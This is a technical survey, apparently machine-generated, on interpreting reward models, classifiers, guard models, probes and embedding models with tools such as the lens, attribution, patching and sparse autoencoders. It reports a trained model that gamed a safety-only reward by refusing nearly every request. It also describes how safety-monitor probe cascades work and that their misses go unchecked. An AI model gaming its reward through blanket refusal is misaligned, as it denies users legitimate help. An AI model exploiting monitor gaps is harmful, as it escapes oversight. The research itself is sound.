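# Interpretability of models whose outputs are not tokens

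## Models that output scores and vectors, and the tools used to interpret them

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network arrives at its output, based on the numbers it computes along the way. Most recent research has dealt with language models, which take in text and output a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. Developers also depend on networks with other kinds of output. A reward model returns a number for the quality of an answer, a classifier returns a category such as "unsafe", and an embedding model turns a document into a list of numbers that a search system can compare with others. Some of these models screen users' requests to a language model, and others supply the scores that developers use to train it.

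Many studies test how reward models behave, but few examine their internals. In *reward-lens*, a paper on a software library for interpreting reward models, Nadaf (2026) argues that this is because the standard tools were built around the part of a language model that outputs words, which a reward model replaces with a part that outputs a score.

### One trunk, several output heads

Nearly all of these models are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, an ordered list of (typically) several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both blocks add their results to the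 vector and leave the earlier contents in place. The running sum is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, unroll it into a single equation, which in lighter notation reads

$$h^{(L)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(a^{(\ell)} + m^{(\ell)}\right)$$

Here $h^{(0)}$ is the token's starting vector, $a^{(\ell)}$ and $m^{(\ell)}$ are the outputs that layer $\ell$'s attention block and MLP add, and $h^{(L)}$ is the final hidden state, which we write as $h$ from here on.

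The output head maps the final hidden state $h$ to the output. In a language model, the output head is the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying $W_U$ by $h$ gives one raw score, or logit, per token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens therefore produces 50,000 logits at every position in the text.

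A developer who wants a score instead can keep the trunk and replace the unembedding with something smaller. Lambert's *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of a textbook on training language models from human feedback, describes the usual reward model as having a linear layer with a single output, applied to the hidden state at the last token. The weights of that layer form one vector $w$, the output direction, and the reward is the dot product $w \cdot h$ plus a constant. The model is trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, each labeled with the answer people preferred. Training fits the two answers' rewards, $r_1$ and $r_2$, so that $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$ matches the chance that a person prefers the first answer, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 5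 to every reward would not change it.

The table compares the main kinds. A subscript gives the position in a text of $T$ tokens. A superscript gives the layer and is omitted for the last layer.

| Model | Output head | Output for a text of $T$ tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | $z_t = W_U h_t$ | One logit per vocabulary token, at every position |
| Classifier | $y = \mathrm{softmax}(W_c h + b)$ | One probability per class, for the whole text or at every position |
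| Reward model | $r = w \cdot h_T + b$ | One number |
| Value head | $v_t = w_v \cdot h_t + b$ | One number at every position |
| Embedding model | $e = p / \lVert p \rVert$, with $p = \mathrm{pool}(h_1, \dots, h_T)$ | One vector of length 1 |
| Probe | $s_t = \sigma(w_p \cdot h_t^{(\ell)} + b)$ | One number per position, or one after pooling |

Real models vary these patterns. A guard model checks whether a prompt or response breaks a policy. The streaming guard model in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) classifies every token of a response as safe, controversial or unsafe while another model is still generating it. The guard model has separate output heads for prompts and responses, and each passes the hidden state through an extra linear layer and a normalisation step before the class weights. The reward model ArmoRM scores 19 objectives at once and combines the scores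 using weights that depend on the prompt. Process reward models score each step of a chain of reasoning, commonly as incorrect, neutral or correct.

A value head can look exactly like the output head of an outcome reward model, which gives the probability at every token that the finished answer will be correct. According to Lambert, the difference is that an outcome reward model learns to predict correctness from fixed labels, while a value head learns to predict the remaining reward, using outputs from the model being trained.

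Embedding models often have no trained output head. They pool the hidden states, for example by averaging them, and rescale the result to length 1. The dot product of two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is used to measure their similarity.

A probe is a small classifier that has no trunk of its own and instead takes its input from the hidden states of another model, often at a middle layer. The probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026), trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, are an example. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) gives the per-token formula in the table and a variant that joins the hidden states of several layers into one long vector. The monitored model computes these states anyway, so adding a probe requires almost no extra computation. Designers must separately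 choose how a probe combines its scores over a long text.

### What the outputs decide

A monitor is any classifier, guard model or probe that watches a deployed model. In the simplest arrangement, a score above a threshold blocks the request or triggers another countermeasure. Kramár and colleagues also tested a cascade with two thresholds. Requests that score below the lower threshold pass, those above the upper one count as attacks, and a language model examines the rest. One such cascade had a lower test loss than the language model alone, at about one-fiftieth of the inference cost. The findings informed the probes that Google has since put into Gemini.

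Cunningham and colleagues built Anthropic's cascade differently. A linear probe screens all exchanges, and a high score sends the exchange to a stronger classifier rather than directly causing a refusal. The probe can therefore raise many false alarms with little effect on users. The full system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. In both designs, no later stage examines exchanges that the probe lets through, so the probe's misses go uncorrected.

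A grader is a model whose scores are used to train another model, or to select or evaluate its outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model in training (the policy) writes answers, a reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The size and direction of the update depend on the advantage, which is the actual reward minus the reward the value head predicted. Outside training, reward models filter data and rank candidate answers so that a system can return the best one. Embedding models rank documents against a query, which determines which documents a search system retrieves and therefore which ones a language model is given when it answers.

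One model can fill both roles. The Qwen Team used Qwen3Guard to interrupt conversations and also used its verdicts as a reward for training a small language model, Qwen3-4B. The reward was 1 if Qwen3Guard labelled both the reasoning and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise. In the mode without written reasoning, the share of safe responses, as judged by a different model, rose from 47.5% to 99.7%, but refusals also rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. The trained model had learned to refuse nearly everything, which earns the full reward when only safety is scored. A second reward added a helpfulness score and capped the reward for refusals and for unsafe answers. Training on it gave 86.5% safe responses and 5.3% refusals.

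### The tools

The lens applies the output head to a hidden state from an earlier layer, to see what the model would output if it stopped there. For a language model this is the logit lens, $W_U h^{(\ell)}$. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) also applies the model's final normalisation step before the unembedding. Barez and colleagues give the example of a twelve-layer model reading the sequence A B C A B, where the token C might enter the top twenty candidates at layer 6 and rank first by the last layer. The tuned lens refines the method by first applying a learned linear correction to each layer's hidden state. Nadaf defines the counterpart for reward models as $w \cdot h^{(\ell)} + b$, which gives one number per layer instead of a ranking of tokens.

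Direct attribution splits the output into the amounts that each component writes straight into it. It follows from putting the sum for the residual stream into the formula for the reward:

$$r = w \cdot h^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(w \cdot a^{(\ell)} + w \cdot m^{(\ell)}\right) + b$$

A model with 32 layers yields 65 such terms and a constant. They add up exactly to the reward if we treat the final normalisation as a fixed rescaling for the given input. For a language model, the unembedding row for the token of interest replaces $w$.

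Activation patching intervenes in the computation. A researcher runs the model on one input, replaces the activation of some component $S$ with the one from a second input, lets the rest of the computation proceed and measures the change:

$$\text{effect of } S = M(x) - M(x_{S \leftarrow \tilde{h}})$$

$M$ is a single number computed from the output, such as the logit of the correct answer. $\tilde{h}$ is the replacement activation, which can also be zero or an average. For a reward model, $M$ is the reward, and a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt make a natural pair of inputs. Putting a component's activation from the rejected answer into the run on the preferred one tests whether that component is necessary for the higher score, and the reverse swap tests whether it is sufficient. Patching each component separately takes many runs, so researchers often approximate the effect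 by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the gradient of $M$, the rate at which $M$ changes as the activation changes. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary:

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i d_i + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each dictionary entry $d_i$ is a feature, and $f_i$ is its strength on the given input, which is zero for most features. The dictionary has several times more entries than the hidden state has dimensions. Training minimises the reconstruction error while limiting the number of active features, either by penalising their strengths or by keeping only the $k$ strongest. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active. In a reward model, the dot product $w \cdot d_i$ gives the reward that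 one unit of a feature adds, and Nadaf points out that this can be calculated without running the model.

Steering adds a chosen vector $v$ to the activations $h$ while the model runs: $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The vector is often a difference of means. For instance, researchers take the average hidden state over requests that a language model refuses and subtract the average over requests it answers. Adding or removing this direction strongly changes how often the model refuses. A probe's weight vector can also serve as $v$.

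Researchers use the same kind of probe to study a model rather than monitor it. They train a small classifier to predict a property of the input, such as its sentiment, from a layer's hidden states. High accuracy shows that the property can be decoded at that layer.

Gradient-based attribution to the input computes how fast the output number $s$ changes as each token's starting vector changes. One common form takes the dot product of the vector and this gradient, $h_t^{(0)} \cdot \partial s / \partial h_t^{(0)}$, which gives one number for each token. The same calculation for the pixels of an image classifier's input produces a saliency map.

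### Models that answer with a verdict token

Some monitors and graders keep the unembedding and give their judgement in words. The generative version of Qwen3Guard takes a policy and a conversation in its prompt and writes a verdict (safe, controversial or unsafe) and a category of harm. Language-model judges work similarly. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt that asks the judge to compare two answers, give a short explanation, and then write A or B for the better answer or C for a tie.

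Such a model also has a numerical score. At the position where the verdict appears, one can subtract the logit of "safe" from the logit of "unsafe":

$$s = z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}} = (u_{\text{unsafe}} - u_{\text{safe}}) \cdot h$$

where $u$ is a token's row in the unembedding. If the logits are 4 and 1, the score is 3, and "unsafe" receives $\sigma(3)$, about 95%, of the probability that the two tokens share. The difference between the two rows plays the part of an output direction, and the full vocabulary is still there, so the logit lens and direct attribution run on these models without modification.

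Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which its strict mode counts as unsafe. If each label starts with its own token, the strict-mode score is $\ln(e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{controversial}}}) - z_{\text{safe}}$. This score is no longer a dot product with one fixed vector, though the logit difference between any two labels still is. When a judge explains its reasoning before choosing between two answers, the score at the verdict position depends on that explanation, so a different explanation of the same answers can lead to a different score.

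Developers give up the verdict token mainly for speed. To check a response as it is being written, the generative version of Qwen3Guard must reprocess all the text so far with each new chunk, while the streaming version classifies each token once. The Qwen Team reports that the streaming version's average performance is about two points lower.

A model's type of output head can't be inferred from its name, so anyone interpreting a reward model has to check its last layer before choosing a tool. Lambert recounts that an early verifier for grade-school mathematics, a forerunner of today's outcome reward models, computed its score from the unembedding's logits with just two extra parameters, a multiplier and a constant. A 2022 outcome reward model expressed "correct" and "incorrect" as vocabulary tokens, and process reward models have traditionally kept a language model's output head as well.

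## What interpretability tools assume about a model's output

The lens, direct attribution, activation patching, sparse autoencoders and steering together rely on six properties of a language model's output that other models may lack. The code often still runs on models without these properties and returns plausible numbers, so users need to know which properties each tool depends on.

### Many labelled output directions

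Each row of an unembedding matrix corresponds to a token and is a direction in the space of hidden states. The logit lens ranks tokens by the dot product of their rows with the hidden state. A vocabulary usually has more tokens than the hidden state has dimensions, so the rows can span the whole space. If they do, any change to the hidden state changes at least one logit.

A reward model has a single output direction. Suppose that hidden states have three dimensions, that $w = (1, 0, 0)$, and that two answers have the hidden states $(2, 5, 0)$ and $(2, 0, 5)$. Then

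$$w \cdot (2, 5, 0) = w \cdot (2, 0, 5) = 2$$

The lens gives both answers the same score, although their hidden states are very different. Suppose a language model has the same two hidden states and an unembedding with the rows $(1,0,0)$ for "good", $(0,1,0)$ for "polite" and $(0,0,1)$ for "correct". The top token is "polite" for the first hidden state and "correct" for the second.

A one-number output head gives the same output for hidden states that differ only at right angles to $w$. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two reward models that Nadaf studied, has hidden states with 4,096 dimensions, and the lens misses 4,095 of them. For a classifier with $K$ classes, a lens can pick up at most $K - 1$ dimensions, because the probabilities depend on the differences between $K$ logits.

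The other dimensions don't affect the score in the last layer, so the lens can ignore them there. Earlier in the network, they can still affect the final score through later layers. Suppose the two hidden states above come from a middle layer, and a later MLP adds half of the second coordinate to the first. The final scores are then 4.5 and 2, but the lens gave 2 for both because the difference had not yet moved into the output direction.

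An embedding model's output keeps all the dimensions of the pooled hidden state, but those dimensions have no labels, so a lens returns only a long list of numbers.

### A last step that is linear, apart from normalisation

Direct attribution requires the last step to be linear, but normalisation is not linear because it divides the hidden state by a measure of its size. If researchers fix the divisor at its value in the original run, the components' contributions still add up to the output, but a component's contribution may not match the effect of removing it.

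For example, let the output direction be $w = (1, 0)$, and let two components write $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$. Their sum, $(3, 4)$, has length 5, so dividing by the length gives a score of $3/5 = 0.6$. Direct attribution assigns all of this score to the first component. Without the second component, the hidden state would be $(3, 0)$ and the score would be 1, so the second component lowers the score by 0.4 even though it writes nothing along $w$.

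*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) measured this error for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small. On 1,000 text sequences, it compared each head's attribution with the change in the correct token's logit when that head's output was subtracted from the final hidden state. The average gap was 49% of the average true effect. In a version of the model fine-tuned to work without normalisation, the gap was zero.

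A reward model that keeps this normalisation has the same weakness. Each answer also has its own divisor, $s_1$ or $s_2$, so when two answers are compared, a component that writes the same vector $c$ for both still receives credit for part of the difference in reward, $w \cdot c\,(1/s_1 - 1/s_2)$. Nadaf's lens skips the normalisation in earlier layers, so its scores for those layers are on a slightly different scale from the final reward.

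Some output heads contain a further nonlinear step that can't be handled with a fixed divisor, such as tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. If two components each contribute 1 before the tanh, the output is $\tanh(2) \approx 0.96$. Removing either one leaves $\tanh(1) \approx 0.76$, so each appears to contribute 0.20, and more than half of the output is attributed to neither. A small MLP used as an output head causes the same problem, and Nadaf's library excludes nonlinear output heads by design. Patching still works on these heads because it requires only the final number.

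ArmoRM is an intermediate case. Its output direction depends on the prompt because the weights of its 19 objectives do. Nadaf's library approximates this direction with the average of the 19 objectives' directions. However, two answers to the same prompt share the same weights, so the score is linear along the direction $\sum_k g_k(x)\, w_k$, where $g_k(x)$ is the weight that prompt $x$ gives to objective $k$, and $w_k$ is that objective's direction, including a fixed linear correction.

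Average pooling over positions is linear, so direct attribution still works, with a set of terms for each position. Max pooling is nonlinear because a small change can switch which position supplies the maximum. A final sigmoid or softmax is not a problem, since researchers can analyse its inputs instead.

The rest of a network is still nonlinear when its output head is simple. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* found that removing normalisation did not make the gradient-based approximation to patching more accurate. The paper attributes the remaining error to other nonlinear parts of the transformer, which a reward model also has.

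### The same coordinates in every layer

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors, explains that the logit lens assumes a concept in an earlier layer already lies along the direction it will have at the output. There is some reason to expect this, because a vector that an early layer adds to the residual stream along an output direction stays there unless a later layer cancels it. But early layers can also write a concept along other directions, which later layers then convert to the output direction.

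*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) showed that the assumption often fails. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some tokens, and its average token probabilities differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the final outputs of a small and a large model from one family differed by 0.0068 bits. Researchers can often spot such a failure in a language model because the lens returns nonsense tokens, but it is harder to spot in a reward model, where the lens returns a plausible number whether or not it works.

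The tuned lens is the usual fix. For each layer $\ell$, it learns a correction, $A_\ell h^{(\ell)} + b_\ell$, that maps the hidden state into the last layer's coordinates, then applies the model's own normalisation and unembedding. Training minimises how far the lens's token probabilities are from the model's final ones, as measured by KL divergence.

For a reward model, the natural target is the final reward $r$. If we leave normalisation aside, training would minimise

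$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(w \cdot (A_\ell h^{(\ell)} + b_\ell) + b - r\right)^2\right]$$

Since $w \cdot (A_\ell h^{(\ell)}) = (A_\ell^\top w) \cdot h^{(\ell)}$, the matrix $A_\ell$ affects the result only through the vector $v_\ell = A_\ell^\top w$. The tuned lens therefore reduces to a linear probe, fitted by regressing the final reward on the hidden state. With 4,096 dimensions, it has 4,097 free parameters per layer instead of almost 17 million. The same method works for value heads. For a classifier, the lens can still be trained with KL divergence, computed over the classes. For an embedding model, it can be trained to minimize the distance to the model's final vector.

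A regression uses any feature that predicts the reward, whether or not later layers use it. If longer answers in the training sample tend to get higher rewards, $v_\ell$ may partly align with a direction that encodes length, even if the model doesn't use length to compute the reward. One alternative is to take $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ from a tuned lens for the original language model and apply $w$ to the result. Belrose and colleagues found that a lens trained on the language model LLaMA worked well on Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from it. But Vicuna still predicts tokens, and training on preferences could change the late layers more than chat fine-tuning does.

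*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which uses average causal effects instead of correlations. A Jacobian is a matrix of the rates at which small changes in each coordinate of one vector change each coordinate of another. The lens averages the Jacobians from layer $\ell$ to the last layer over 1,000 prompts to get $J_\ell$, then multiplies the hidden state $h^{(\ell)}$ by $J_\ell$ and applies the unembedding to the result. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ leaves the hidden state unchanged.

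With a single output direction, this lens also reduces to one vector per layer, $J_\ell^\top w$, which is the average gradient of the reward (again leaving normalisation aside). This vector gives no weight to a length direction that later layers ignore. But *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) warns that an average Jacobian may not behave like the Jacobian for any actual input. For example, if a property raises the reward on half of the prompts and lowers it equally on the others, its average effect would be zero.

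The tuned lens also has known limits on language models. Anthropic found that when a prompt requires intermediate steps that the model doesn't write out, the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the final answer. A regression on the final reward does this by design, because it gives the best forecast of the reward from each layer. In *LatentLens* (2026), a study of image inputs to language models, the tuned lens scored 1.8 percentage points higher than the logit lens on one of four models and lower on the other three.

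### A natural contrast

Adding a constant $c$ to every logit of a language model leaves the probabilities unchanged:

$$\frac{e^{z_i + c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{z_i}}{e^c \sum_j e^{z_j}} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A single logit has no meaningful zero point, so researchers usually study the difference between two logits. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use a sentence in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone. Their metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A component that raises the logits of all names equally does not change this metric.

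Interpretability software can rely on the fact that adding the same constant to every logit leaves a language model's probabilities unchanged. For example, the `transformer_lens.weight_processing` module in TransformerLens, a widely used library, subtracts the average row of the unembedding from every row by default. If the unembedding has only one row, that row is the average, so this step would set it to zero.

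Reward models trained on preferences have a similar freedom. Their training rule, known as the Bradley–Terry model, uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Write $r(x, y)$ for the reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, let $c(x)$ be any function of the prompt alone, and define $r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)$. Then

$$r'(x, y_1) - r'(x, y_2) = r(x, y_1) + c(x) - r(x, y_2) - c(x) = r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)$$

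If two reward functions differ only by a constant on each prompt, they predict the same preferences and have the same training loss, so the preference data can't be used to choose between them. The constant can be different for every prompt, which leaves the rewards much less determined than if only a single number could be added to all of them.

Suppose a model assigns rewards of 3 and 1 to two answers to prompt A, and rewards of 10 and 9 to two answers to prompt B. It predicts that people prefer the first answer with probability 88% for A and 73% for B. Subtracting 8 from both rewards for B gives 2 and 1 and changes neither prediction, but the better answer to B now has a lower reward than the better answer to A instead of a higher one. The data therefore supports only comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

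More generally, we can draw a graph that joins any two items that people compared. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, explains that one constraint fixes all the scores if the graph is connected. In preference data, the answers to each prompt are usually connected only to each other, so each prompt has its own free constant. But a neural network shares its weights across prompts, so the constants it learns are not random. *ResponseRank* (2025) concludes that comparisons are meaningful only between items, or features of items, that are connected by similar comparisons in the training data.

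This freedom matters when rewards from several models are combined. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), a study of groups of reward models, points out that taking the lowest or median reward is meaningless if the models' rewards are offset by different constants. It adds a small penalty on $(r(x, y_1) + r(x, y_2))^2$ to the training loss, which pulls each pair's rewards towards a sum of zero. This removes the ambiguity, but doesn't make rewards comparable across prompts. Two excellent answers to one prompt and two terrible answers to another would both have rewards centred on zero.

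Lens curves, attributions and patching effects for a reward model should therefore measure the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt. A tuned lens should also be fit to these differences, because one fit to raw rewards may mostly learn to predict $c(x)$.

Other output heads need a different contrast. Labels fix the zero point of a classifier or probe with a sigmoid output: adding 5 to its score changes the predicted probability. It has no built-in pairs, so the researcher has to construct inputs that differ in one respect. A value head learns to predict rewards and inherits any prompt constant they contain, which cancels when the algorithm subtracts the predicted value from the reward. For an embedding $e$, the contrast needs two other texts, as in $e \cdot e_A - e \cdot e_B$, the difference between its similarities to texts A and B. (Training also leaves embeddings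 some freedom to rescale their dimensions.)

Patching summarises a model's output as one number, so its results depend heavily on the metric chosen. Heimersheim and Nanda warn against relying on probabilities. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy and rank miss any contribution too small to cross a threshold. They recommend computing several metrics, but put most trust in the logit difference, which changes smoothly and is almost linear in the residual stream.

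The choice of metric can change where an effect seems to be. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched MLPs in GPT-2 XL while the model recalled facts. The paper's ratio for how important the last token of the fact's subject was came to 4.33 using probability and 1.22 using the logit difference.

For a sigmoid output, the equivalent of a logit difference is the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which is the score before the sigmoid. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of competing instructions in Llama 2, shows why the choice of scale matters. Moving a token from 99% to 99.9999% changes its probability by less than one percentage point but requires adding 9.22 to its logit. A reward difference is already on the log-odds scale, since $r_1 - r_2$ is the log-odds that a person prefers the first answer. Nadaf's library also divides the patching effect by the original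 reward difference, so a value of 1 means the patch removed the whole preference. This ratio becomes unstable when the two answers are nearly tied.

A patch that merely damages a model can look like a recovery, whether the researcher measures a logit difference or a reward. On the altered input, the model often strongly favours the wrong token, so damage can reduce that token's lead over the right one. Damage can also raise a rejected answer's reward by moving an unusually low value towards the average. For logit differences, Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately. A reward model has only one output, so a researcher would need a control instead, such as patching in activations from an unrelated text.

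### A standard measure of damage

To test a sparse autoencoder, researchers replace a hidden state with its reconstruction and measure how much worse the model's output gets. They use the same approach to test an ablation, which removes a component's output or replaces it with an average. Language models already have a suitable measure, the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model assigns high probability to the actual next token. A common alternative is the KL divergence between the original and altered probabilities, which can be computed without knowing the actual next token.

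*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) notes that KL divergence has an advantage over logit differences because it is never negative. An alteration to a model can raise the logit difference on some inputs and lower it on others, so the errors can cancel in an average. Changes in a model's reward can cancel in the same way.

A preference-trained reward model has a close equivalent. Let $p = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$ be its original prediction for a pair of answers, and $q$ its prediction after the alteration. The damage is

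$$p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1 - p)\ln\frac{1 - p}{1 - q}$$

If a reconstruction shrinks a reward difference from 2 to 1, the prediction falls from 88% to 73% and the damage is 0.067. A simpler measure, the share of pairs whose order changes, would show no damage here. Order is enough for picking the best of several answers, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly. But reinforcement learning also uses the size of the rewards, so a measure of order alone can miss changes that affect training.

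An SAE's reconstruction error is not a substitute, because it weights errors in all dimensions equally, while the reward depends on only one of them. In the three-dimensional example, suppose an SAE reconstructs $(2, 5, 0)$ as $(0, 5, 0)$. The squared error is 4 and the original vector's squared length is 29, so by this measure the SAE has kept 86% of the vector, even though it has lost all of the reward.

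Value heads predict quantities in units of reward, so a reasonable measure of an alteration's effect is the average squared change in the prediction, relative to how much the values normally vary. For a classifier, researchers can still use the KL divergence over its classes. For a probe, they can measure the change in log-odds and the share of inputs that cross the threshold, which is the share of decisions the alteration would change.

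For vectors, the cosine between the original and altered output may not reflect how much a change matters, though it is the obvious measure. *Understanding Layer Patching in Model Size Interpolation* (2026) compared ways of choosing which layers to patch when combining a larger and a smaller language model. Choosing by KL divergence or by perplexity, a form of the cross-entropy loss, gave significantly better models than choosing by cosine similarity. Cosine similarity suits embedding models better because search systems use it. But a tiny change can still reorder nearly tied documents, so researchers should also check how many of the top results stay the same.

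### An output that people can read

Interpreting a feature involves describing both what activates it and what it does to the output. In a language model, both descriptions can come from text. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active on sentences about business competition and makes the model more likely to write about war. Together, the two descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

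"Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions" compares three ways of collecting evidence for a language model that writes descriptions of another model's features. The standard method uses the texts on which the feature is most active. VocabProj applies the unembedding to the feature's vector and lists the tokens it promotes or suppresses most. TokenChange amplifies the feature while the model being studied runs and lists the tokens whose logits change most. VocabProj and TokenChange both need a model with an output vocabulary.

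One test of feature descriptions assumed that the model's output was text. It amplified a feature, let the model write, and did the same with two random features. A judge model then picked the set of texts that it thought matched the description. For SAE features from the residual stream of Google's Gemma 2, the judge picked correctly for 56.5% of the VocabProj descriptions and 49.2% of the standard ones. Guessing would give 33%. The standard method usually did better on a second test, which measured how well a description captured what activates a feature. Combining methods worked best on both tests.

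Only the standard method works fully on a reward model. The counterpart of VocabProj is the single number $w \cdot d_i$, which does not show what the feature means. Steering produces a new score instead of new text. The steering strength also needs a new rule, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues set it by fixing the KL divergence between the steered and original token probabilities. One could instead fix the average change in preference probabilities.

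Researchers can get readable evidence indirectly. They could steer a reward model, have it rank a fixed set of answers again, and read the ones that rise. With an embedding model, they could read the documents that a steered query retrieves, and with a classifier or probe, the inputs whose classification changes. These methods all depend on the chosen set of texts. If none of the answers contains a false citation, the new ranking can't reveal a feature that rewards false citations.

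The table shows how far each output head meets the assumptions, except the third. Whether layers share coordinates depends on the trunk, and researchers have to check it for each model. For a probe, the last relevant layer is the one whose hidden states the probe takes as input.

| Assumption | Classifier | Reward model | Value head | Embedding model | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many labelled output directions | One per class | One | One | Many, but unlabelled | One |
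| Linear last step, apart from normalisation | Yes, unless it has a tanh or MLP | Yes, unless it has an MLP; ArmoRM only within a prompt | Yes, if a single linear layer | Yes with average pooling, no with maximum pooling | Before the sigmoid, if the probe is linear |
| Natural contrast | Another class | Another answer to the same prompt | Another continuation of the same prompt | Similarity to two other texts | None built in; needs matched inputs |
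| Measure of damage | KL divergence over classes | KL divergence of preferences, or changes in order | Squared change in predicted reward | Cosine and overlap of search results | Change in log-odds and in decisions |
| Readable output | Class names only | No; re-ranked answers | No | No; retrieved documents | No; inputs that change sides |

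## Classifiers and relevance rankers

Classifiers differ least from language models, because their output head also has one labelled row for each possible answer. Relevance rankers, which search systems use to sort documents, return a single score. Researchers have applied the lens to image classifiers and have traced much of the computation in one small ranker to individual attention heads.

### The lens in class space

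An image transformer cuts a picture into square patches, turns each patch into a vector and processes the vectors like the tokens of a text. It adds one extra token, the classification token, which starts out the same for every image. In most of these models, the output head multiplies the final hidden state of this token by a matrix $E$ with one row per class. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, applied the same matrix to every token after every layer:

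$$p_i^{(\ell)} = E\, h_i^{(\ell)}$$

This is the logit lens with classes in place of the vocabulary. Vilas and colleagues measured how clearly a patch points to the correct class. They ranked the classes from highest to lowest logit, divided the correct class's position (counting from zero) by the number of classes, and subtracted the result from 1. With 1,000 classes, a patch that ranks the correct class eleventh scores 0.99.

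The lens worked on image patches even though six of the seven models tested had learned to classify images from the classification token alone, so nothing in their training required it to. In the last layer of ViT-B/32, the model examined most closely, the lens ranked the correct class first for 60.7% of patches. This figure ranged from 52% to 90% across the seven models, and scores rose from layer to layer.

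Interventions showed that the patches got their class information from one another. When the researchers set the attention weights between different patches to zero, the 60.7% fell to 0.12%, about chance for 1,000 classes. Blocking the patches' attention to the classification token changed nothing. When the researchers deleted all the patches that showed the object, 38.7% of the remaining background patches still ranked the correct class first, compared with 56.2% before. The class vectors therefore seem to encode an object's typical surroundings as well as the object.

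Vilas and colleagues argue that the lens has an advantage over probes. They trained a separate linear probe for each position and layer, and in some inner layers the probes identified the class more accurately than the lens did. But when they deleted patches in the order of the probes' scores, the order did not predict which patches the model needed. A ranking based on the lens did much better, and the model kept its accuracy after losing up to 60% of the patches ranked least important. However, the two rankings are not fully comparable, because the lens ranking used the gradient of the lens output with respect to the classification token's attention. That gradient measures how much a patch would contribute to that token, while a probe's score measures only what the patch contains.

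The class-space lens is now used routinely. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) applies it to the classification token to find the layer at which the correct class first ranks highest. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) cites an earlier use on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions.

### Choosing a contrast among classes

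A classifier's logits, like a language model's, have no meaningful zero point, so a component's effect depends on which classes the researcher compares. Suppose a classifier has the classes impala, ibex and zebra, and one component responds to horns by adding $(2, 2, 0)$ to their logits. If all three logits were 1 before, they become 3, 3 and 1. The probabilities of "impala" and "ibex" each rise from 33% to 47%.

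Measured on the impala logit alone, the component contributes 2. But it does nothing to decide between impala and ibex:

$$(z_{\text{impala}} + 2) - (z_{\text{ibex}} + 2) = z_{\text{impala}} - z_{\text{ibex}}$$

Its contribution against zebra is 2. The component raises the log-odds of "impala" against both alternatives together from −0.69 to −0.13, a contribution of 0.57. Each number is correct for a different comparison. Someone investigating why the model mistook an impala for an ibex needs the contribution to the difference between the impala and ibex logits, and a list of the components that raise the impala logit most would mislead them.

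To compare attention blocks with MLPs, Vilas and colleagues counted how often a block's output had a higher logit for the correct class than its input did. A block that raised every class's logit equally would score well on this measure. Their main measure avoids this problem by using the rank of the correct class, which does not change when all logits rise by the same amount.

With two classes, there is no need to choose which score to explain. Some relevance rankers have one output for "relevant" and one for "not relevant", which makes them equivalent to a model with a single score, the difference between the two logits.

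### BM25 and the retrieval axioms

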